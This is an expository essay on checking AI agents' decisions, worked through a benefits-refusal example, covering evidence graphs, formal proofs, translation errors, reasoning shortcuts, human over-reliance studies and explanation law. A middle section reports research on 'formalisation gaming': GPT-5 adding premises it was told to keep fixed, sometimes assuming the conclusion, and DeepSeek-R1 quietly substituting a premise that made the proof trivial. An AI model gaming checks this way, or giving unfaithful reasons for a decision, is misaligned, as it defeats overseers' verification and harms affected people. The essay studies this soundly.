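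Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, give language models a different role. Their agent answers questions about tables and documents, and builds a graph of its evidence while it works. Code computes the figures, and the model says what they mean. The graph grows in three ways:

- When the agent runs code, the system automatically records which variables went into each new value.
- With a command called *bind*, the agent attaches a sentence to a computed value, such as "the monthly income is 5,200 dollars".
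- With a command called *infer*, the agent draws a new statement from earlier ones and writes down its justification.

A reader can follow the links from any statement in the final answer back to the raw data. The figures are checkable in the strict sense because rerunning the code confirms them. The inferences are sentences, and another model judges during training whether they hold. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that *bind* guarantees only that a value exists, so the agent could attach a misleading sentence to a real number.

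They measured the share of claims in an answer that could be recovered from the evidence the agent had exposed. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.6 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for the best of the other systems, GPT-5.4 with a Python tool. The small model's answers were about as good overall as those of Claude Opus 4.5 (73.7 and 73.2 on a combined score).

However, well-supported claims don't guarantee a right answer. When the researchers left out the stage that trained the model on complete examples, the share of supported claims rose to 95.0 per cent, but the overall score fell to 37.8. The model had learned to make claims it could support, but not to solve the problem.

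An evidence graph could still help the household's adviser. Suppose the agent had written `income = pay * 52 / 12`. The graph would link the income to the pay, and the pay to the slip, so the income would count as traceable to the raw data. But the agent typed in the 52 itself, so the graph wouldn't link that number to anything in the file. An adviser looking for figures without a source would find it straight away.

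## What does a verified output leave unproved?

The proof of the refusal is valid, but it assumes a monthly income of 5,200 dollars when the household earns 2,600. A checker tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so it doesn't detect that the income is wrong.

Two chains of steps lead to the proof, one for the facts and one for the rules:

```
household's pay ──> pay slip ────────> recorded facts ──┐

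├──> proof ──> refusal
law ──────────────> written policy ──> formal rules ────┘
```

The checker verifies only that the refusal follows from the recorded facts and formal rules. In the refused claim, the recorded facts do not match the pay slip. Even an agent that read the slip correctly could still have proved a wrong refusal if the employer had printed the wrong amount.

A missing fact can have the same effect. Suppose the household has a disabled member, which raises its limit to 5,500 dollars, and the agent doesn't record this. A rule engine that treats anything it can't derive as false will apply the ordinary limit and refuse. A solver without that default can't prove either outcome until somebody supplies the fact, which is slower but safer.

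### When the logic doesn't say what the sentence meant

Translating the rules can introduce errors. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts these errors into four kinds. The table illustrates each kind with an invented rule, "refuse the claim if income exceeds the limit, unless the household has lost its home".

| Kind of error | What the formal version contains |
|---|---|
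| Mistranslation | "If the agency refuses the claim, income exceeds the limit", which reverses the rule |
| Omission | "Refuse if income exceeds the limit", without the exception |
| Fabrication | "This household has not lost its home", which nothing in the file supports |
| Contradiction | Two statements that can't both be true, from which a solver can prove anything |

All four versions can be grammatically correct logic, so a solver will reason from them without complaint.

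Some sentences also have more than one correct translation. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book". It can mean that each student read some book, or that there is one book they all read:

$$\forall y\,(\text{Student}(y) \to \exists x\,(\text{Book}(x) \land \text{Read}(y,x)))$$

$$\exists x\,(\text{Book}(x) \land \forall y\,(\text{Student}(y) \to \text{Read}(y,x)))$$

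A translation must preserve mistakes as well as truths. Suppose the agent writes that the household earns 1,200 dollars every two weeks and therefore 5,200 dollars a month. A faithful formal version is false. If the translating model changes "every two weeks" to "every week", the formal version becomes true and the checker passes it. *FaithformBench* (2026) therefore requires valid steps to stay true and invalid steps to stay false, but adds that this isn't enough. A program that turned every valid step into "1 = 1" and every invalid one into "1 = 2" would meet both conditions, though its output would have nothing to do with the original claim.

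### How often do translations go wrong?

Clark and Katz had three small open-weight models translate English sentences into logic. On three standard test sets, between 66.1 and 73.6 per cent of the translations matched a reference. On a harder set of long sentences that they wrote, only 23.1 per cent did. Of the 3,000 translations of those sentences, 1,288 were malformed, which does little harm because a solver can't parse them. Another 1,020, about a third, could be parsed but didn't match the reference.

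Larger models probably do better, but the evidence on them is less direct. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then from that English into logic again. A solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. On the first attempt, they were equivalent for 44.7 to 67.1 per cent of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. These aren't accuracy rates, because a mismatch can come from the translation back into English, and two matching versions can share an error.

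*Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes "symbol drift", in which a translation into formal logic becomes unstable when the same content is worded differently. If a policy used both "pay period" and "wage interval", a model might create two unrelated symbols, and a rule about one would not apply to the other.

Errors in the test data make published accuracy figures less reliable. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements into a logic of events over time, removed 48.43 per cent of its benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. It then scored 96.4 and 100 per cent on the two most strictly filtered sets. Translating clear sentences may therefore be a nearly solved problem, but legislation contains many unclear ones.

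### What it costs to check a translation

The simplest check is to ask another language model whether the translation is right. In Clark and Katz's tests, the model that did this best accepted 98.8 per cent of the correct translations in their harder set but rejected only 49.9 per cent of those containing one deliberate error.

A stricter method compares several independent translations. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Three language models translate the answer into logic, and a solver tests whether the translations agree. In the strictest setting, the service approves an answer only if all three agree and the answer follows from the formal policy. The researchers made 1,689 decisions with each setting:

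| | One translation (per cent) | Three that must agree (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved | 28.0 | 14.9 |
| Other answers wrongly approved | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong approvals among all decisions | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong approvals among all approvals | 7.8 | 5.6 |

The service's advertised soundness of more than 99 per cent comes from the third row, which divides wrong approvals by all decisions. A service that approved nothing would therefore score 100 per cent. Someone with an approved answer needs the last row, which shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards caution, but they chose it because their customers ask how likely any request is to be wrongly approved.

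Reducing wrong approvals also means that the service fails to approve about 85 per cent of valid answers. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds. Agreement among the three models does not catch a misreading that they all share.

Amrollahi and colleagues also used their round trip for repair. When the two formal versions differed, they had a model judge which translation step had failed and redo it. This raised agreement to between 78.9 and 94.7 per cent, with the best results when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the failures. Each successful repair in that arrangement took about six to eight model calls. An automatic comparison of meaning still flagged about 16 per cent of the rules that passed, but that comparison is unreliable on legal text, so the true share could be higher or lower.

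Clark and Katz use a program, rather than a language model, to judge translations. It analyses each sentence with a hand-built grammar of English, produces the readings the grammar allows, and uses a solver to test whether the proposed translation matches one of them. A reasoning program then answered a question only if every sentence involved had passed. All its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 per cent of the questions in the three standard sets. Clark and Katz had also adapted the checking program to each set's conventions, and somebody would have to adapt it again for a benefits code.

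A grammar can allow a reading that no speaker intends. For example, the program sometimes accepted "no A is B" as a translation of "some A is not B". In a benefits case, that would turn "some member of the household is not working" into "nobody in the household is working".

### Can a model fit the translation to the answer?

If one model writes both the premises and the proof, it could pick an answer first and then choose premises that lead to it. Kim and colleagues call this formalisation gaming. Under their definition, an error counts as gaming if it lets a proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed, whether or not it was deliberate.

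Researchers tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each model had to translate the premises into Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, and write a proof. The researchers told the model to prove a conclusion true in one run and false in another, and to report failure in either run if it couldn't. If the problem is consistent, a faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs. In some runs, the researchers also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

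Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. The models mostly reported failure when they couldn't prove the requested answer. On the larger problem set, both proofs succeeded for only 7 to 11 of the 203 problems, and most of those problems were faulty. The hint had some effect. Among proofs that led to a wrong answer, a model acting as judge found unfaithful premises in 35 per cent with the hint (only 17 cases) and 16 per cent without it (only 12 cases).

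Separating the two tasks caused more trouble. The model first wrote the premises and was then told to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of the cases the researchers examined, it had assumed the conclusion. A program can catch added premises by comparing the premises before and after the proof.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed premises, but its errors in writing them were harder to catch. One problem stated that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and asked whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as if it were already about the Olympics. It had noted in its reasoning that this interpretation would make the theorem trivial. The proof was valid, and the judge missed the substitution.

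These were logic puzzles, and the researchers did not test stronger pressure on the models. A caseworker's note might influence a claims agent differently. The agency could reduce that risk by having one component read the pay slip and finalize the facts before any component sees the note.

### Right decisions from wrong concepts

In some neuro-symbolic systems, the network that supplies the facts learns concepts such as "pedestrian" only by being corrected when the final decision is wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can produce a reasoning shortcut, where the system reaches correct decisions through wrong concepts.

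Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian:

$$\text{stop} \leftrightarrow \text{red light} \lor \text{pedestrian}$$

Suppose the network reports a red light whenever it sees either one:

| What is on the road | What the network reports | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stops, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops, correctly |
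| Both | Red light | Stops, correctly |
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly |

Every decision is right, so training does not correct this confusion or others like it. The network must report "neither" when the road is clear, but in each of the other three situations it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning concepts produce perfect decisions, and only one is correct.

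The error affects the car's behavior when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. Because the network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the car drives on in an emergency even when a pedestrian is there. The explanation was wrong even before the change, since it would have given a red light as the reason for stopping for a pedestrian. Formal verification has the same problem. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, but that proof doesn't protect pedestrians if the network never reports one.

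A benefits system could learn a similar shortcut from past grants and refusals. Pay of 1,200 dollars every two weeks and pay of 600 dollars every week both come to 2,600 dollars a month. A network that mistook one for the other would get both the amount and the frequency wrong but still make the right income decision. The mistake would matter if the agency introduced a rule that applied only to people paid weekly. A language model that learned the word "weekly" from ordinary text is less exposed to this problem, though it can still misread a pay slip.

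Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the range of situations in the training data, the kinds of mapping the network can learn, and the training objective. They argue that a different neuro-symbolic architecture won't remove the problem by itself, and that accuracy on training data can't reveal it.

The most direct remedy is for people to label the concepts in training examples, so that training also corrects the network when it mistakes a pedestrian for a red light. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to find effective remedies that need little of this labeling.

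Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. Suppose the car also trains on emergencies, in which it must stop for pedestrians but may pass a red light. The network now has to detect whether a pedestrian is present, and only four of the 27 assignments still give perfect decisions. All four identify pedestrians correctly, but three are sometimes wrong about the light when a pedestrian is also present. Other methods anchor each concept to typical examples or make the network less confident when several concepts would fit. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) develops the first approach.

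Later work shows that a network can easily satisfy a rule without learning the concepts the rule refers to. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P then Q" by always predicting that P is false. A network trained on "if a member is disabled, apply the higher limit" could satisfy the rule by never recognising a disability. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a network that sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum can read every pair that adds up to ten as 8 and 2.

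Researchers are also looking for ways to tell in advance whether a set of rules determines its concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a search for every assignment of concepts that satisfies the rules. Checking only for swaps between two concepts can miss shortcuts, since the paper constructs a case in which three or more concepts are exchanged in a cycle. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when such exchanges account for all the wrong assignments. They don't account for the one in the traffic example, where reporting a red light for everything merges two concepts instead of exchanging them.

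### Rules with something missing

Even a perfect translation can be incomplete if the source text is incomplete. An and colleagues examined an airline's policy that said passengers might get a refund if their departure was delayed by at least five hours. The policy didn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim, so someone at the airline had to decide.

The same policy stated that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated weren't entitled to a refund, and listed exceptions in a later section. The automatic translation included both this general rule and a rule granting refunds to passengers who were denied boarding, but didn't connect them. The solver found the conflict when someone asked about denied boarding. If the translation had left out the exception, the solver would have found no conflict and could have proved that the passenger was owed nothing.

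Benefits rules contain many of the features that cause such gaps. Amrollahi and colleagues found that the rules their system couldn't repair often had exceptions, combined conditions or thresholds that depended on another fact. An income limit that varies with household size and disability is one such threshold. Their system also handled each rule separately, so it could miss a definition or exception elsewhere in the code. In *NeuroSTAR*'s study of driving law, the main obstacle was that the formal language had no term for something the law mentioned.

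### Permitted, but why this action?

A complete and correct specification may still permit several actions. Suppose the agency's policy lets the agent either request a missing pay slip or refuse the claim. Two households each leave out a slip. The agent requests the slip from the first household and refuses the claim of the second, whose file contains a caseworker's note. Each action has a valid proof that the policy allowed it, but neither proof explains why the agent treated the households differently.

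The agency could remove the choice by requiring the agent to request the slip first. It could also require the note to make no difference:

$$\text{decision}(\text{file with note}) = \text{decision}(\text{file without note})$$

A proof that one refusal was permitted can't show whether the note in the claim file affected it, because that requires comparing two runs. The agency would have to rerun the claim without the note, or prove something about how the agent behaves on every file.

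### How the doubts add up

A decision usually depends on several premises, and a small chance of error in each adds up. Suppose that a claim depends on five facts, that the agent reads each correctly 98 per cent of the time, that the translation of the rules is right 95 per cent of the time, and that all these errors are independent. The chance that every premise is sound is

$$0.98^5 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86$$

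So about 14 claims in every 100 would have at least one false premise, though the checker might accept all 100 proofs. If each claim relied on 20 facts instead of five, the share with no false premises would fall to about 63 per cent.

Between 85 and 95 per cent of claims would have sound premises, whether or not the errors are independent. The figure would be 85 per cent if no two errors fell in the same claim, and 95 per cent if the reading errors occurred only where the translation was also wrong. Some false premises are harmless. An agent that read 1,250 dollars instead of 1,200 would calculate an income of 2,708 dollars, which is still below the limit.

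However, an agency would probably translate its rules once and use them for every claim. The 5 per cent would then be the chance that the agency's formal rules are wrong from the start, and every claim that depended on a faulty rule would go wrong in the same way until somebody noticed.

### Can a person inspect the premises?

Defenders of formal methods reply that a proof leaves only its premises open to doubt, and a person can inspect those. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that symbolic components turn a black box into a "glass box", in which an auditor can see which rules and inferences led to a decision. This is largely right for the refused claim. The proof depends on only three facts and three rules, whereas a decision that a language model makes by itself comes with no such list. Anyone who compares the proof's facts with the pay slip can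 find the false one.

There is some evidence that inspection works. For the airline policy, people spent several hours reviewing the formal rules using automatic tests. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. The sample was small, and the reviewers had used some of these cases during their work, although about a third were new.

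But a premise can be hard to check even when it is available for inspection. The Amazon service turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a study of people reviewing changes to rules about who may use a computer system. A tool that gave them a readable description of which requests the rules allowed raised accuracy on the hardest task from 39 to 93 per cent.

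A reviewer also needs something to check the premises against. Anyone can read the premise "red light", but only someone with the camera image can tell that the object was actually a pedestrian. An omitted exception doesn't appear among the premises, so the reviewer has to start from the law and look for what the formal rules leave out.

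## Which kind of explanation helps people catch a wrong decision?

Anyone who compares "weekly" with the pay slip can see that the refusal is wrong, but somebody has to make the comparison. Suppose a caseworker reviews the agent's decisions before the letters go out. Researchers study this kind of arrangement by giving people a task, an AI's recommendation and sometimes an explanation, and recording each person's final answer. They call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice:

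$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{wrong recommendations shown}}$$

A caseworker who overruled every decision would score zero, so a study also needs to measure how often people reject good advice.

### Explanations made people agree more often

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many early experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

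Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance exam. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the exam.

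On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer reached 88 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

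The same happened on the exam questions. A person wrote those arguments, including the ones for wrong answers, so clumsy machine-written text can't explain the result. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less.

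### An explanation people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. When an AI judges a review, for example, highlighted words show what influenced it, but a person still has to read the whole review to know whether the judgment is right.

They contrast this with asking an AI whether a maze has a way out. If the AI only answers "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws a path, the person can follow it and check that it crosses no walls. Like the certificates that accompany verified outputs, the path is much easier to check than to find.

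Even a poor adviser can be useful if people can check its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time works with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, and solves the other problems alone, the expected accuracy is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

Fok and Weld also list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. Of the 24 where the explanation did not let people verify the answer, 21 showed no such gain, and the other three showed it even without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

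A check may show that the AI's reason is wrong without showing whether its decision is wrong. If the AI's path crosses a wall, its reason fails, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a caseworker who discovers that the household isn't paid weekly knows that the reason for refusal was wrong, but she has to redo the calculation to know whether the household qualifies.

Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. This seems right for the caseworker's task. The agent might refuse because of the caseworker's note in the file, but send a letter that cites the income and includes a copy of the pay slip. The letter would be unfaithful, but the caseworker could still use it to catch the mistake.

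### Checking has to be cheap

People don't always check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to choose the correct exit from a maze out of four options. The AI suggested an exit, usually with 80 per cent accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The path crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

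The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort the path saves. Checking a path takes almost as much work as solving a small maze but much less than solving a large one, so more people use the path in large mazes.

How the AI presented the path also affected how often people caught its mistakes. When it gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version, and each saw only about three wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent.

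In a simplified form of this framework, a person checks the advice when

$$c < p \times L$$

Here $c$ is the effort of checking, $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, and $L$ is what the person loses by missing a mistake. In the refused claim, the caseworker makes the effort, but the household bears most of the loss. A conscientious caseworker will care about that loss, but one with a long queue may still approve the refusal without opening the file.

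The mazes were also a favourable test because every wrong explanation contained a visible error, such as a path through a wall. A letter that wrongly says income exceeds the limit contains no such visible error.

### Tests with language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on answers written by language models. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with advice from a fictional AI called Theta. The advice came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

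| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (per cent) | Wrong answers accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links to sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people accept more of both the right and wrong answers, as in the older experiments. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which supports Fok and Weld's argument, since a source gives the reader something to check. When people got both an explanation and links, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they got neither.

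The effort of checking mattered here too, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link usually gave the wrong answer. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be because more careful people opened more links.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in answers to particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. A refusal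 letter that gave a household's pay as "1,200 dollars every two weeks" and its income as "5,200 dollars a month" would also contradict itself, and these figures suggest that many reviewers would miss the mistake.

Other studies of language models had similar results. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) studied 136 people and found that those who trusted the AI and its explanations more tended to perform worse. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. They were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill the gaps themselves. A caseworker who already expected a refusal might therefore overlook a gap in the agent's reasoning about the household's pay.

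### Does the format of the reasoning matter?

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats for presenting GPT-5's reasoning on 50 people, with errors planted in some of the reasoning. People located the error 95.5 per cent of the time when the reasoning was plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1 per cent of the time when it was a plan followed by its execution, though most people preferred this second format.

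People also reported non-existent errors more often with the plan (19.2 per cent) than with the plain text (7.7 per cent). But each person judged each format only once in this task, and the rates are consistent with only five false alarms out of 26 for the plan and two out of 26 for the text. The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly. They therefore tested whether people can find a flawed step, which is easier to arrange than testing whether people overturn a wrong decision.

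In *ReTrace* (2025), diagrams helped people understand how a model's reasoning was structured but didn't make them better at judging whether its answers were right. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text and 16 or 17 of 18 with the diagrams, though the questions were too easy to show much difference.

No published experiment seems to have shown the same people a rule trace, a fluent rationale and a formal proof of the same decision. The nearest comparison is *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), in which 62 people judged whether a set of formal rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. The rules appeared as a logical formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

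Participants chose among three verdicts and were right 45 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the formats. They tended to approve the rules they saw, doing well on valid rules but usually misjudging those that allowed the team to lose. People familiar with formal methods were more accurate but also overconfident. Siu and colleagues had also examined 25 papers claiming that such rules are easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

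This result seems to conflict with the study by Vatsa and colleagues, in which a readable description of access rules greatly improved people's accuracy. The results probably differ because Vatsa and colleagues' tool computed which requests the rules allowed. The English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment only translated the formula line by line, so people still had to work out its consequences.

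*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers two other aids for people without training in logic: a timeline and a short explanation that links each part of the formula to the original sentence. These would help more with reviewing an agency's formal rules than with checking one refusal, because working out everything the rules permit is much harder than checking a proof that rests on three facts.

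*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studies how the accuracy of a chatbot's suggestions affects caseworkers who advise people on programmes such as food assistance. Nava PBC, which built a chatbot for this work, describes a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers. Both concern the effect of good and bad answers, so they don't settle which kind of explanation would help a caseworker reject a bad answer.

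### What the caseworker would see

The experiments suggest looking at how much work each format would leave for the caseworker who reviews the refusal.

| Format | What it shows about the household's pay | What she has to do to catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Letter citing the income | Nothing | Open the file and redo the sum |
| Chain of thought | Perhaps "the household is paid weekly", somewhere in the text | Find the sentence, doubt it and open the pay slip |
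| Proof tree from the rule engine | "Pay period = weekly", with the pay slip as its source | Open the pay slip and compare one fact |
| Execution trace | "Every two weeks" from the file and 52 from the agent | Notice that the two conflict |
| Solver's minimal set of facts | "Periods = 52" | Recognise that 52 means weekly pay, then open the pay slip |

The execution trace is the only explanation that contains both the mistake and the evidence against it. They are next to each other in the twelve-line example, but in a long run they could be thousands of lines apart. The proof tree is short, and she can see from it which document to open, but she still has to open it. The agency could save her that step by showing the relevant part of the pay slip beside the line "pay period = weekly", much as the highlighted path appeared on the maze itself.

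An explanation might make little difference for a claim as simple as the household's. Checking it means reading one pay slip and doing one sum, which is like solving a small maze, where the explanation saved too little work to change people's behaviour. An explanation should help more when the file has several jobs and irregular wages.

A formal proof could also make caseworkers less likely to open the pay slip if the screen says only that a checker has verified the decision. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and a "verified" label could have the same effect. An experiment could test this by giving caseworkers valid proofs with false premises, with and without the label.

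### What organisations ask for

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions. Of these, 76.1 per cent rated audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical for trusting its decisions. Slightly more, 80.2 per cent, gave the same ratings to automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy.

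The researchers work at Credo AI, an AI governance company, and don't explain how they chose the executives, so the percentages may not represent organisations in general. They also interviewed ten practitioners and experts, who wanted records of an agent's chain of thought and tool calls as well as its inputs and outputs. One called such records a "gold-mine" for debugging. That is plausible, but an engineer looking for a known fault has more time and a stronger reason to search than a caseworker approving hundreds of letters.

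The survey measures demand for audit trails, but the experiments give good reasons not to treat demand as evidence of benefit. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study preferred a format in which they found fewer errors. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each answer was justified. Answers with explanations but no links averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong.

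## What does a person need in order to contest an agent's decision?

Once the refusal letter has gone out, the household has to persuade somebody to change the decision. Before the appeal deadline, it needs to know the grounds for the refusal and the facts the agency used. How much of this information it can demand depends on where it lives.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

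The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. Article 15 then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score showing very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual assessment had rated her as not creditworthy.

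The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used. It must also be concise and easy to follow, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that, for a credit profile like hers, it could be enough to explain how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

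For the refused claim, a letter on that model might read:

> We recorded your pay as 1,200 dollars a week, which comes to 5,200 dollars a month. The limit for a household of three is 2,900 dollars. If you are paid every two weeks, your monthly income is 2,600 dollars and you qualify.

The household would notice the mistake in the first sentence. The words "actually applied" also legally require the explanation to be faithful. If the caseworker's note had caused the refusal, this letter would not meet that requirement, however clear it was.

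A person will find it harder to test whether an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The customer could have used the list to check the explanation. The CJEU did not adopt these demands. If an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give the material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at risk, so the company that supplies a claims agent couldn't block access just by calling its system secret.

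This household may get more help from another right, which lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected. The CJEU points out that checking the data falls under this right, separately from the right to an explanation, and applies it to a credit profile that a company generated itself. The household could therefore probably demand to see the entry "pay period = weekly" and have it changed, without learning anything about how the language model works.

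The GDPR spells out a right to contest automated decisions that rest on a contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decisions instead, as it probably would for benefits, that law has to provide suitable safeguards of its own. A benefits agency might also argue that its decisions aren't fully automated because a caseworker approves each refusal. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling in which the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision because another company "draws strongly" on it. The same principle might apply to an agent's output if a caseworker approves refusals without opening the file, but that is an inference from a case about credit.

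### The AI Act and its moving dates

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can also ask the organisation using an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A person doesn't have to show that the decision was fully automated.

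It's not settled when people can start using this right under Article 86. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on a plain reading the right already applies. But the postponed sections include the one that defines which systems are high-risk, so a lawyer could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027.

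Under the amending law's official text on EUR-Lex, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installed its agent in 2026 and did not significantly change its design might therefore argue that it owed nobody an Article 86 explanation until August 2030.

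### Reasons given at the time in American law

In the United States, the closest match to the CJEU's standard is in lending law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The reasons must therefore be faithful, as under the CJEU's standard, but they can be less detailed. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it could give "income" as a reason and leave out the pay period. The Act doesn't apply to food assistance.

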